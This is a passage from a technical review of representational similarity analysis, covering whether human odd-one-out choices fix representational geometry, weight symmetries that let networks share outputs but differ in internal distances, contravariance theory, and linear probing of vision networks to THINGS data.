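|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 5 | 5.1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **System B** | 5.1 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

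Each system always groups the closest pair in a triplet and rejects the third item:

| Triplet | Closest pair in A | Closest pair in B | Odd one out in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1–2 (5) | 1–2 (5.1) | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1–2 (5) | 1–2 (5.1) | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3–4 (5.1) | 3–4 (5) | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3–4 (5.1) | 3–4 (5) | 2 |

The systems make the same choice on every triplet, but the Spearman correlation between their RDMs is only 0.37. Pairs 1–2 and 3–4 share no item, so no triplet contains both and the choices can't show which pair is closer. Swapping these two distances alone would lower the correlation only to 0.94. Most of the difference comes from the other four pairs. Any three of the four items include either pair 1–2 or pair 3–4, and that pair is always chosen as the most similar. The order of the four longer distances therefore never affects a choice, so system B can have them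 in exactly the reverse order.

Six distances can be ranked in 720 orders, and 48 of these produce the same four choices. The orders for A and B differ as much as any two of the 48 can. Counting the choices would give both systems the same matrix, with a similarity of 1 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and 0 for all the others.

In a larger set, each pair is compared with many more pairs, so the choices constrain the distances more tightly. Two arguments suggest that the choices can eventually determine the geometry as the set grows.

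### What choice probabilities add

One argument is that, because human choices vary randomly, enough repeated choices can distinguish two systems that most often make the same choice. Suppose A and B follow the softmax rule at T = 1, with similarity equal to minus the distance. Given items 1, 2 and 3, both still reject item 3 most often. But A's second most common rejection is item 2, at 26%, whereas B's is item 1, at 13%.

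The probabilities also allow a comparison between pairs that never appear in the same triplet, such as 1–2 and 3–4. In system A, for the triplet 1, 2, 3, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of rejecting items 3 and 2 is 1, so the distance 1–3 is 1 longer than 1–2. The triplet 1, 3, 4 shows that 1–3 is 0.9 longer than 3–4, so 3–4 must be 0.1 longer than 1–2. Repeating this for the other pairs gives all six distances, apart from an unknown constant that is the same for all of them and doesn't affect a Pearson or Spearman correlation.

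Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, proved a general result of this kind for a related task, in which people say which of two items is closer to a third. With enough noisy answers, one can recover all the squared distances, including the constant, if there are more than d + 2 items in d dimensions. The proof assumes a known formula linking distances to probabilities.

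With human data, researchers have to assume a formula such as the softmax. They also rarely observe the probabilities directly, because nearly every THINGS triplet has only one answer. A probability calculated from many people's answers is also ambiguous. If 26% of responses reject item 2, each person may have about a one in four chance of rejecting it, or about a quarter of people may have a different geometry from the rest. The calculation above would assume the first explanation in both cases.

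### When comparisons fix the arrangement

The other argument needs only the order of the distances, but it requires a great many items. Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1960s that the complete order of the distances in a large set of points almost determines where the points are, and *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and von Luxburg, 2014) proved it. As the number of points grows, any two arrangements with the same order become nearly identical after shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling, none of which affects a correlation between RDMs.

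With few points, a point can often move slightly without changing the order of any distances. As more points fill the gaps, each has less room to move before some comparison changes. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) extended the result to comparisons that share an item, such as whether item 1 is closer to item 2 or to item 3. These comparisons are closer to what experiments collect, although an odd-one-out answer contains less information because it doesn't order the two longer distances.

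These proofs assume that:

- the items are points in a Euclidean space whose number of dimensions is known and fixed;
- the points become dense throughout a connected region of that space;
- every comparison of the relevant kind is available and correct.

The THINGS data fall short on all three. The number of dimensions is an estimate, which has ranged from 44 to 66. If it were unlimited, the comparisons would restrict the model very little. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) notes that any set of answers about n items, even a noisy one, can be fit perfectly in n − 2 dimensions.

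The 1,854 objects are too few to densely fill a space with 49 or 66 dimensions. Even a cube in 11 dimensions has 2,048 corners, more than the number of objects. If the objects form separate clusters, such as animals and vehicles, the region they occupy may also be disconnected. More than 99% of the triplets have no answer, and about a third of individual answers differ from the majority.

More data would help, but the amount needed grows with the number of dimensions. Jain and colleagues cite a minimum of 2dn log n comparisons for n items in d dimensions. Muttenthaler and colleagues give a formula for how many responses guarantee that a model's error rate on new triplets is at most 10 percentage points above its training error rate. For 1,854 objects and 44 dimensions, it gives about 6.6 million responses. This is a worst-case figure, and SPoSE and VICE both predict well with fewer. But the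 guarantee covers only choices, and the four-item example shows that even predicting them perfectly can leave the distances undetermined.

### Asymmetry and context

Even unlimited data would yield a single table of similarities only if people have one. Tversky's 1977 experiments gave reasons to doubt this. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky explained the asymmetry by treating each item as a set of features:

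s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of items a and b, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features increase the similarity, and features that only one item has reduce it. If people give more weight to the distinctive features of the item they are asked about, α is greater than β. Asking about China then produces a lower similarity, because more of China's distinctive features come to mind.

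Odd-one-out trials and on-screen arrangements don't measure the similarity of a to b separately from that of b to a, so they can't reveal an asymmetry even if there is one.

Tversky also found that similarity depends on the other items present. When people chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, the most common answer was Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the most common answer was Hungary. People could group the countries by political system in the first set and by geography in the second. A softmax with fixed similarities can't produce this reversal, because the ratio between the probabilities of choosing Sweden and Hungary would depend only on how similar each is to Austria.

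Some context effects don't cause this problem. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people might group a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but group milk with wine when it is wine. Fixed similarities can explain this if milk is more similar to wine than to a tomato. According to Mur and colleagues, recent geometric theories can also accommodate context effects like those Tversky found, as Nosofsky's adjustable weights did. But the weights then differ between contexts, and pooling all triplets into one matrix averages over those differences.

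The average also depends on which objects are in the set. In a set of mostly animals, the third object would usually be another animal, so people would group a cat and a dog less often. Instructions can also narrow the context. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an odd-one-out experiment in which separate groups judged the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where they would expect to find them. The researchers built a separate model of similarity for each basis. The THINGS instructions don't specify a basis for comparison, so people can change theirs between triplets.

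### Judgements compared with brain responses

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes SPoSE's dimensions as "interpretable as the latent structure of human cognition". If this phrase refers to the geometry of the visual system, researchers can test the claim by comparing judgements with brain activity. Hebart and colleagues found that their matrix of judgements matched fMRI patterns best in high-level visual areas on the underside and outer side of the brain. In magnetic recordings of brain activity, the match began 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. The judgements therefore reflect something about visual processing, but the match is only partial.

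Mur and colleagues compared the arrangements made by their 16 participants with scans of four other people who had seen the same 96 images. The judged distances had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with the distances in IT cortex, higher than with those in early visual cortex or any of the computational models tested. The correlation was 0.34 among pairs of animate objects, 0.19 among pairs of inanimate objects, and −0.16 among pairs with one of each, so much of the overall match came from the division between animate and inanimate objects.

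People's judgements also separated humans from other animals and natural objects from artificial ones, divisions that were weak in IT. Human IT resembled monkey IT more than it resembled human judgements. Mur and colleagues suggest that IT distinguishes the categories that matter to all primates, and that other brain systems add distinctions specific to humans. On this account, a judgement depends on a further readout after IT, so a network could match the judgements well and IT poorly, or the reverse.

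King and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with images from 48 categories of objects and scenes. Their participants' judgements grouped related categories, such as different means of transport, but these groups were largely missing from the responses of visual cortex. Language may contribute to the difference, since people may judge a picture partly by what they could say about it. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, converted image captions into vectors using language models trained only on text. These vectors matched human judgements of the images better than the features of networks trained only on images did.

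In the studies by Hebart and Mur, the people who judged similarity were not the people who were scanned. *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used data from eight people who did both. Each spent 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs of natural scenes. The Spearman correlation between a person's similarity judgments and the similarities of their own fMRI patterns averaged only 0.146, although it was statistically significant for all eight.

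This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.39 from Mur and colleagues, who averaged over people before correlating and looked only at IT. Chong and colleagues kept each person separate and combined 19 visual regions, including early ones. Noise probably lowered the correlation as well. The correlation rose to 0.198 when the researchers replaced the measured responses with less noisy predictions from a model of each person's brain. The predictions also did not reproduce the pattern of which participants judged alike, though eight people give only 28 pairs for testing this.

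## Why identical outputs allow different internal distances

The simplest case in which a readout compensates for a different representation is a network with two layers of connections and no nonlinear units. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights, W₁, which gives the hidden representation W₁x. The readout multiplies this by a second table, W₂:

output = W₂W₁x

Let Q be any linear transformation that has an inverse, such as a rotation or a stretch. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes

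W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before for every possible input. No test of the network's answers can detect the change, however many items the test includes.

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ can change the hidden layer's representational similarity matrix (RSM), which contains similarities instead of distances, measured here as the dot products of the items' patterns. If the columns of X are the inputs, the RSM changes from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X. QᵀQ has no effect if Q is a rotation or a reflection, but most other transformations change the distances between items.

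Suppose three items have the hidden patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the readout adds the two numbers. One choice of Q stretches the first coordinate tenfold. Another leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6).

| | Original | Stretched | Sheared | Output of all three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1, 1 | 10, 1 | 1.8, 0.6 | 2 |
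| Readout weights | 1, 1 | 0.1, 1 | 1, 0.33 | |

The distances between the items are:

| | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | Pearson correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | |
| Stretched | 10.05 | 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Sheared | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With only three distances, extreme correlations are easy to produce. With more items, how freely the distances can change depends on the number of hidden units. For h units, QᵀQ contains h(h + 1)/2 numbers that can vary. Two units give 3 such numbers, one for each distance in the example. There are 4,186 distances between 92 items, and it would take 91 units to give that many numbers.

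The argument applies to choices the network makes through its readout. A researcher who instead infers choices from the hidden distances may get different ones. In the stretched network, items 1 and 3 are closest, so item 2 is the odd one out, but in the sheared network the odd one out is item 3.

### Which solutions fix the geometry

Braun and colleagues (2025) derived equations for every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data. The transformation Q accounts for only some of these solutions. A network can also represent differences between inputs that don't matter for the task, as long as the readout ignores them or cancels them out. They sorted the solutions into four classes, according to what the weights minimise besides the error. In the table, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W.

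| Class | Also minimises | Hidden RSM |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

A task in which a network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy shows how much freedom the general solutions have. One set of weights solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden patterns formed the outline of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden patterns. The minimum weight-norm RSM reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each minimizing a different norm, and still have RSMs that don't fully agree.

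Good performance on new data doesn't constrain the RSM, because the output for a new input depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise barely constrains it either. Such noise adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which favours the least-squares solutions, but these leave the RSM almost unconstrained.

With noise in the weights, by contrast, an error in a readout weight does more damage if the hidden unit is very active, and an error in a first-layer weight does more damage if the readout amplifies it. Braun and colleagues showed that, with suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. If the inputs in the three-item example are the original patterns themselves, this sum is 6 for the original network, 6.7 for the sheared one and 203 for the stretched one. A network with the lowest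 possible sum, 4.9, puts items 1 and 2 at the same point because the output doesn't distinguish them.

The researchers also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set. Next, they made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as copying units or adding units with no outgoing connections. These changes also reshaped the RSM without affecting accuracy on test images. When the researchers added noise to the weights, most of the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals.

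The elephants prove that such solutions exist, but Braun and colleagues had to search for them. Ordinary training from small initial weights gave an RSM that reflected the digit classes. They made no assumptions about learning in their analysis, and they note that training may favour economical solutions.

### Networks with nonlinear units

Most networks contain nonlinear units, such as the common ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A shear mixes the inputs of different units, and in general no readout can undo this mixing after the ReLU. But multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10, so a network can still compensate for the stretch in the example.

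Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer. They took a catalogue of weight changes known to preserve a network's function exactly and proved that all of them affect the hidden activity in just three ways: by scaling features, duplicating them or adding new ones. A feature here is the list of one unit's responses to all the items. The RSM is then a sum of two parts:

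RSM = Σ γⱼfⱼfⱼᵀ + Σ δₖuₖuₖᵀ

The function requires the features fⱼ in the first sum. The features uₖ in the second sum are extra, and their effects cancel out or never reach the output. Scaling or duplicating a feature changes its positive weight, γⱼ or δₖ.

Duplication alone can have a large effect. Suppose two networks both contain the animal unit and the size unit described earlier. Network A has nine copies of the animal unit, and network B has nine copies of the size unit. Each network divides the outgoing weight equally among the copies, so both give the same outputs. These are their squared distances:

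| | Mouse–elephant | Mouse–toy car | Mouse–truck | Elephant–toy car | Elephant–truck | Toy car–truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| **Network B** | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The Pearson correlation between them is −0.32, although the networks have the same features and the same function.

Adding hidden units allows still more variation. Theiss and colleagues compared the possible representational similarity matrices (RSMs) of a ReLU network with a fixed reference RSM, such as one from a brain recording. The range of possible correlations widens as the hidden layer grows, up to a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes. If the inputs have at least P − 1 dimensions for P items, which is normal for images, the correlation can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. Adding P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum is always enough,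 which comes to 4,185 units for 92 images.

Ordinary training can also produce very different geometries on an easy task. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Starting from random weights, they obtained six types of solution in two families. RSMs from different families were almost uncorrelated. However, the families solve the task with different functions, so in this case testing other inputs could tell them apart.

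Minimising the weights can restore a unique RSM here too, under conditions that all six solutions meet. Doing so removes the added features and gives each remaining feature a weight that reflects its contribution to the output.

### Outputs that are only nearly the same

The arguments so far assume identical outputs, but a model never matches human choices that exactly. Does a near match constrain the representation less?

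*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for classifiers and language models. These models compute answer probabilities by applying a softmax to the dot products between the input's representation and a vector for each possible answer. Suppose two such models have representations of the same size and give identical probabilities for every input. Earlier work had shown that their last-layer representations can then differ only by an invertible linear transformation, provided that the representations and answer vectors span all the dimensions. The models must therefore encode the same information in the same linear form, but the distances can still differ, as they do under Q.

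Even this guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues constructed two models whose representations formed one cluster per answer, with the clusters in a different order in each model. They then lengthened the answer vectors, which made both models more certain of the same answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a measure that equals 1 for representations related by a linear transformation stayed at or below 0.001. The relative probabilities of "truck" and "ship" still depend on where the clusters lie, but they make almost no difference to the divergence once a model is almost certain that a picture shows a cat.

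The researchers saw similar reordering when they trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other, though the two had almost the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18). This shows that networks can perform about equally well with different internal arrangements, but it doesn't test the theorem directly, because the networks' output probabilities differed considerably. The last layer also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for a cluster to be near all the classes it resembles.

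Comparing outputs more strictly does constrain the representation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that models have similar representations, up to a linear transformation, if their logits are close enough. Logits are the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, and they reveal differences between models even on very unlikely answers. Human choices rarely provide this information, because most THINGS triplets have only one recorded answer.

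### Symmetries in the items

Even two equally simple codes can have different RSMs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle and whose preferred directions are spaced 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative.

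If the preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a stimulus in any of these directions activates one neuron. Any two of the four stimuli are then 1.41 apart. If the preferred directions all turn by 45° and the stimuli stay the same, each stimulus activates two neurons. Opposite stimuli are still 1.41 apart, but neighbouring ones are now only 1 apart. A readout that turns with the preferred directions recovers the stimulus direction perfectly in both cases.

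Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved a general version of this result. If a task and the distribution of stimuli treat all directions alike, rotating the whole code leaves the expected error unchanged, as long as the readout rotates with it. The same holds for other symmetries, and for noisy neurons if the noise depends only on their responses. The result doesn't cover tasks that single out certain directions, such as deciding whether a picture is upright.

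The effect is smaller when many broadly tuned neurons cover the circle. For n such neurons, where n is a multiple of 4, the similarity between two stimuli can vary by at most (2/n)tan(π/n) as the code rotates, on a scale where a stimulus's similarity to itself is 1. This maximum is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. If each neuron responds to only a narrow range of directions, the variation can remain large even with many neurons.

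Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. In a network with 15 hidden units, the randomness of the batches caused the units to line up in only four directions. These directions kept turning as training continued, and the RSM drifted with them. Adding a penalty on activity silenced all but four units but didn't determine which way those four pointed, so such a penalty isn't always enough to select one RSM.

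In another experiment, the researchers trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of a single handwritten Japanese character. They estimated the orientation of each network's code and analysed the networks with 15 active units. The absolute value of the orientation correlated at 0.76 with the similarity between two images 25° apart, but at only 0.03 with the reconstruction error. The more two networks differed in orientation, the less their RSMs agreed, with a correlation of −0.91.

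These stimuli were evenly spread over all rotations, unlike ordinary photographs. The researchers also found that the RSMs of standard vision models changed when they rotated an image, but they don't claim that the rotated codes are functionally equivalent. They call the effect a confound because people can mistake it for a difference in function. Someone studying how neurons divide up the work might want to measure that same difference.

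### The case that hard tasks force a match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that most of this freedom disappears when networks solve hard tasks without redundant units. The idea comes from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who proposed in 2024 that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They called this the contravariance principle. It would explain why networks that perform better on practical tasks often predict brain responses better, and why networks trained only to label photographs develop units that detect edges, as neurons in early visual cortex do.

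The theory compares two networks by the inputs to their units. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear transformation plus a constant shift converts the unit inputs of one network into those of the other without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, though matched ReLU units may each differ in scale.

Yamins and Nayebi first proved that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, they are strongly aligned at the earlier one. A ReLU unit puts a bend in the network's response wherever its input crosses zero. A linear transformation can't create, move or remove a bend. If the two networks' responses at the later layer differ only by a linear transformation, their bends must be in the same places, so the units that cause them must match.

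This argument covers only units whose bends affect the task. Yamins and Nayebi therefore define a task's difficulty for a given layer as m, the smallest number of such units a network needs to reach a given error. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them have a match in the other network. For example, if a task needs 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 of the 100 have a match.

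The zippering theorem removes the need to know that both layers are aligned. It starts from weak alignment at the last layer, which two networks with identical outputs satisfy. If the networks are minimal, meaning no unit in a layer is redundant, the units in the second-to-last layer must match one to one. The same reasoning then applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input. There are exceptions, but a network with randomly drawn weights has zero probability of being one. Training doesn't draw weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it could favour the exceptions.

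Real networks never match exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. The share of units in layer r that match with an accuracy of at least θ is no less than

1 − e²L² / [(1 − θ)²d]

where e is the mismatch at the last layer and L is the product of one constant for each layer in between. Each constant limits how much a mismatch can grow on the way back through its layer. If every constant were 2, going back five layers would multiply e² by 1,024. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these constants for standard networks, so the bound doesn't yet say how closely two real networks should agree.

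The theory has some experimental support. Networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear step, diverged after it, and converged again at the next layer. In transformers, the design behind most language models, the theory predicts matching units only inside certain components. The running sum that passes from layer to layer needs to match only up to a linear transformation.

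Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is likely to be "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They also suggest that researchers should worry less about finding the right measure for comparing the two.

### Correcting the matrix for scale and duplication

Yamins and Nayebi themselves show that RSA is an exception to this advice. Their theorems establish which features two networks share, but not how many copies of each a network contains. Yamins and Nayebi prove that two networks can be perfectly aligned in the weak sense and have the same set of features, yet have an RSA score well below 1 because one contains more copies of a feature. Extra copies affect the raw distances that RSA compares, whereas linear regression can give them less weight.

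Differences in scale can also change internal distances, even in a network with no redundant units. Strong alignment allows each ReLU unit to have its own scale, so the tenfold stretch in the three-item example would count as a perfect match under the theory, even though the distances correlate at only 0.50.

Yamins and Nayebi build on the work of Theiss and colleagues to propose a correction. They first remove the redundant units, leaving m essential features. They then compute a core RSM in which each feature counts equally:

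core RSM = (1/m) Σ fⱼfⱼᵀ / ‖fⱼ‖²

Dividing by ‖fⱼ‖² removes the effect of scale, and each feature counts only once, however many copies of it the network had. If two networks are weakly aligned at successive layers and meet the theory's other conditions, their core RSMs are identical. In the example with the animal and size units, the correlation would rise from −0.32 to 1.

Equal weighting discards information about how much the network relies on each feature. A second version, closer to the minimum-norm solutions of Theiss and colleagues, weights each normalised feature by the size of its responses times the size of its outgoing weights. Multiplying the responses by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves this product unchanged. However, different ways of penalising features can give different core RSMs.

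Either correction requires knowing which units are copies and which affect the output. A researcher can work this out for a small artificial network, but it is much harder with a brain recording of a small share of the neurons, and impossible with a similarity matrix inferred from choices, which contains no units. Yamins and Nayebi point out that recording more neurons of one kind than another has the same effect on an RSM as duplicating features.

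Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, linear regression should track behaviour better than raw RSA does. An earlier comparison of many models found the opposite. They reply that the comparison included many networks with random weights and poor performance, to which the theory doesn't apply. The reply is reasonable, but the prediction still needs a test on networks that perform well.

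### How far the two sides disagree

The theorems don't contradict one another. Braun and colleagues describe every solution to a task in a linear network, and Theiss and colleagues describe a large family of equivalent nonlinear networks. Yamins and Nayebi consider only minimal solutions to hard tasks, and they agree that raw RSMs can differ between equivalent networks. The code for directions on a circle isn't a counterexample to their result, because the task is easy by their definition. A network can reproduce a point on a circle without any bends if each unit can have a constant added to its input.

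The disagreement is about whether real networks are minimal. Theiss and colleagues object that developers usually enlarge their networks for harder tasks. The harder task rules out some solutions, but the additional units create new ones, so the total variety doesn't necessarily shrink. Yamins and Nayebi answer that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not the total number of weights. Larger language models keep improving when they also get more data and computation, which suggests that the extra units are useful.

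That is evidence against most units being idle, but a layer could use every unit and still represent some features several times. Yamins and Nayebi don't give a measured value of m for a real network. They suggest estimating it by narrowing layers or removing units and observing when performance falls.

Experiments with wider networks partly support their view. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks with different starting weights on an artificial classification task and found that wider ones learned more similar representations. Extra width makes more geometries possible, but training evidently doesn't produce one at random. But much variation remains in practice, since the geometries of different vision networks correlate at 0.2 to 0.5, as mentioned earlier. Those networks differed in design and training, so comparing them doesn't directly test a theory about two solutions to the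 same task.

### Whether similarity choices are a hard task

The contravariance argument supports inferring matching geometry from matching choices only if making the choices is a hard task. For a small set of items, it is not hard, since many different arrangements produce the same choices.

Predicting the THINGS choices is more demanding, but 44 to 66 numbers per object are enough to do it almost as well as the noise allows. A common vision transformer represents an image with 768 numbers. A readout that predicts the choices could therefore ignore most of the representation, and the ignored part would still affect the distances.

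The number of dimensions isn't the same as m, however. SPoSE and VICE store a vector for each object they were trained on. A network has to compute the relevant information from the pixels, and to do this for any new photograph it must recognise a huge variety of objects. This could well be a hard task in Yamins and Nayebi's sense, though nobody can say how hard without an estimate of m. The last few layers, which only have to turn a recognised object into a choice, might need far fewer units than the earlier ones.

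Even when the task is hard, the theorems apply only if both systems produce nearly the same outputs. People disagree about many triplets, so the data can't show whether a model meets this condition. In a zero-shot evaluation, the network also never learned to make these choices. Its geometry reflects whatever it did learn, such as labelling photographs, while human vision developed under different demands. Yamins and Nayebi expect systems that solve different tasks to agree less than systems that solve the same one.

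They advise neuroscientists to replace simplified experiments with complex tasks that use natural stimuli, because simple tasks have too many solutions. An odd-one-out test with a few dozen pictures of isolated objects is much closer to a simplified experiment.

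## What fitting a network to human choices does to its geometry

Vision networks often disagree with people about which item is the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision networks pick the cat, because they respond more to background colour and texture. Researchers can improve the agreement by fitting a linear transformation of the network's representations to human choices. But this is the same kind of change as the transformation Q, which rearranged the distances between items without affecting the network's output. A fitted network may therefore predict human choices from a geometry that the original network didn't have.

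### Zero-shot evaluation and linear probing

Let X be a table of a network's responses, with one row per image and one column for each of its p units. A second table, W, has p rows and p columns and transforms the responses. The similarities between the images are then

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

Each entry of S is the dot product of two images' transformed patterns. The softmax rule described earlier turns the three similarities in a triplet into choice probabilities.

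In a zero-shot evaluation, W is the identity matrix, which leaves X as it was, so the choices depend on the network's own similarities. In linear probing, a computer searches for the W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/N) Σ log P(observed choice) + λR(W)

The first term measures the fit as SPoSE does, averaged over N choices. R(W) is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme transformations, and λ sets its strength. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used the sum of the squared entries of W. If λ is too large, this penalty shrinks W towards zero and makes all three choices equally likely. Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan, in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a different penalty:

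R(W) = ‖W‖² − (tr W)²/p

Here tr W is the sum of W's diagonal entries. This penalty is zero if W multiplies every unit by the same number, so a large λ returns the network to its original geometry. The two penalties lead to equally accurate predictions when each has its best λ.

Improving a network's fit to human choices can change the distances between its representations. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to animals and −1 to vehicles, and another with 1 to large things and −1 to small ones. The dot product is 0 for a mouse and an elephant, 0 for the mouse and a toy car, and −2 for the elephant and the toy car. At T = 1, the elephant and the toy car are each the odd one out 47% of the time. If people usually pick the toy car as the odd one out, the fit can halve the output of the size unit. The dot products become 0.75, −0.75 and −1.25, and the toy car is then the odd one out 74% of the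 time. The mouse was equally far from the other two, but is now twice as far from the toy car as from the elephant.

A full W is extremely flexible, with over a million adjustable numbers for a network with 1,024 units. If a network has at least as many units as there are images, and its patterns for them are linearly independent, W can be chosen to produce any possible table of dot products among those images. A good fit to the images used for fitting would then provide no information about the network, so both studies tested their transformations on triplets of images they had held out.

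### Early results with fitted networks

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, used a simpler transformation with one weight per unit. They predicted the similarity of images i and j as

sᵢⱼ = Σ wₖfᵢₖfⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the response of unit k to image i and wₖ is the unit's weight. They collected ten ratings for every pair of images in six sets of 120. The table gives the share of the variance in the ratings that their best network explained. In the "new pairs" column, the test pairs were new but the individual images could also appear in the training pairs. In the "new images" column, they could not.

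| Image set | Unfitted | Fitted, new images | Fitted, new pairs | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Fitting helped in every image set, but much of the improvement was limited to the images used in the fitting. The weights also transferred poorly between sets. Those fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variance for furniture, less than the unfitted network did. Peterson and colleagues expected this, because each set covers a narrow range of images and so informs the weights of only some units. When they fitted the same weights to all six sets together, the explained variance rose from 30% to 60%.

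Peterson and colleagues also tested the fitted similarities on a different task. They applied the weights to new images, grouped the images into categories by similarity, and asked people to learn the categories by trial and error. People learned categories based on the fitted similarities more easily than categories based on the unfitted ones. With older, hand-designed image features, fitting made the categories harder to learn. The network's weights had therefore captured something that people use outside the rating task. The researchers compare the weights to attention, like the context-dependent weights in Nosofsky's theory. On this view, an unfitted network is a poor comparison because it has no information about which features matter for the task.

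In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a wide range of networks with the THINGS choices. A network's zero-shot accuracy was almost unrelated (r = 0.099) to its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Making ImageNet networks larger did not consistently bring them closer to people's choices either. The training data and objective had much larger effects. For example, networks of the same design had quite different zero-shot accuracies when trained with different objectives.

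Linear probing improved the agreement substantially. The transformations were fitted only to THINGS choices, but they also improved the match to two other collections of images that people had arranged on a screen. The best networks, trained on captions or a very large set of labelled images, reached 60–61.5% accuracy on THINGS, compared with 64% for VICE and a ceiling of about 67%. Caption-trained networks performed similarly whether they were trained on 400 million or 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

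### Testing whether the best-fitting network is the right one

These results show that a linear transformation can predict human choices from the information in many networks. Researchers often go further and conclude that the network that predicts these choices most accurately has the most human-like representation of objects. Avitan and Golan tested this conclusion by simulating data from a known model and checking whether the analysis identified that model, a method called model recovery.

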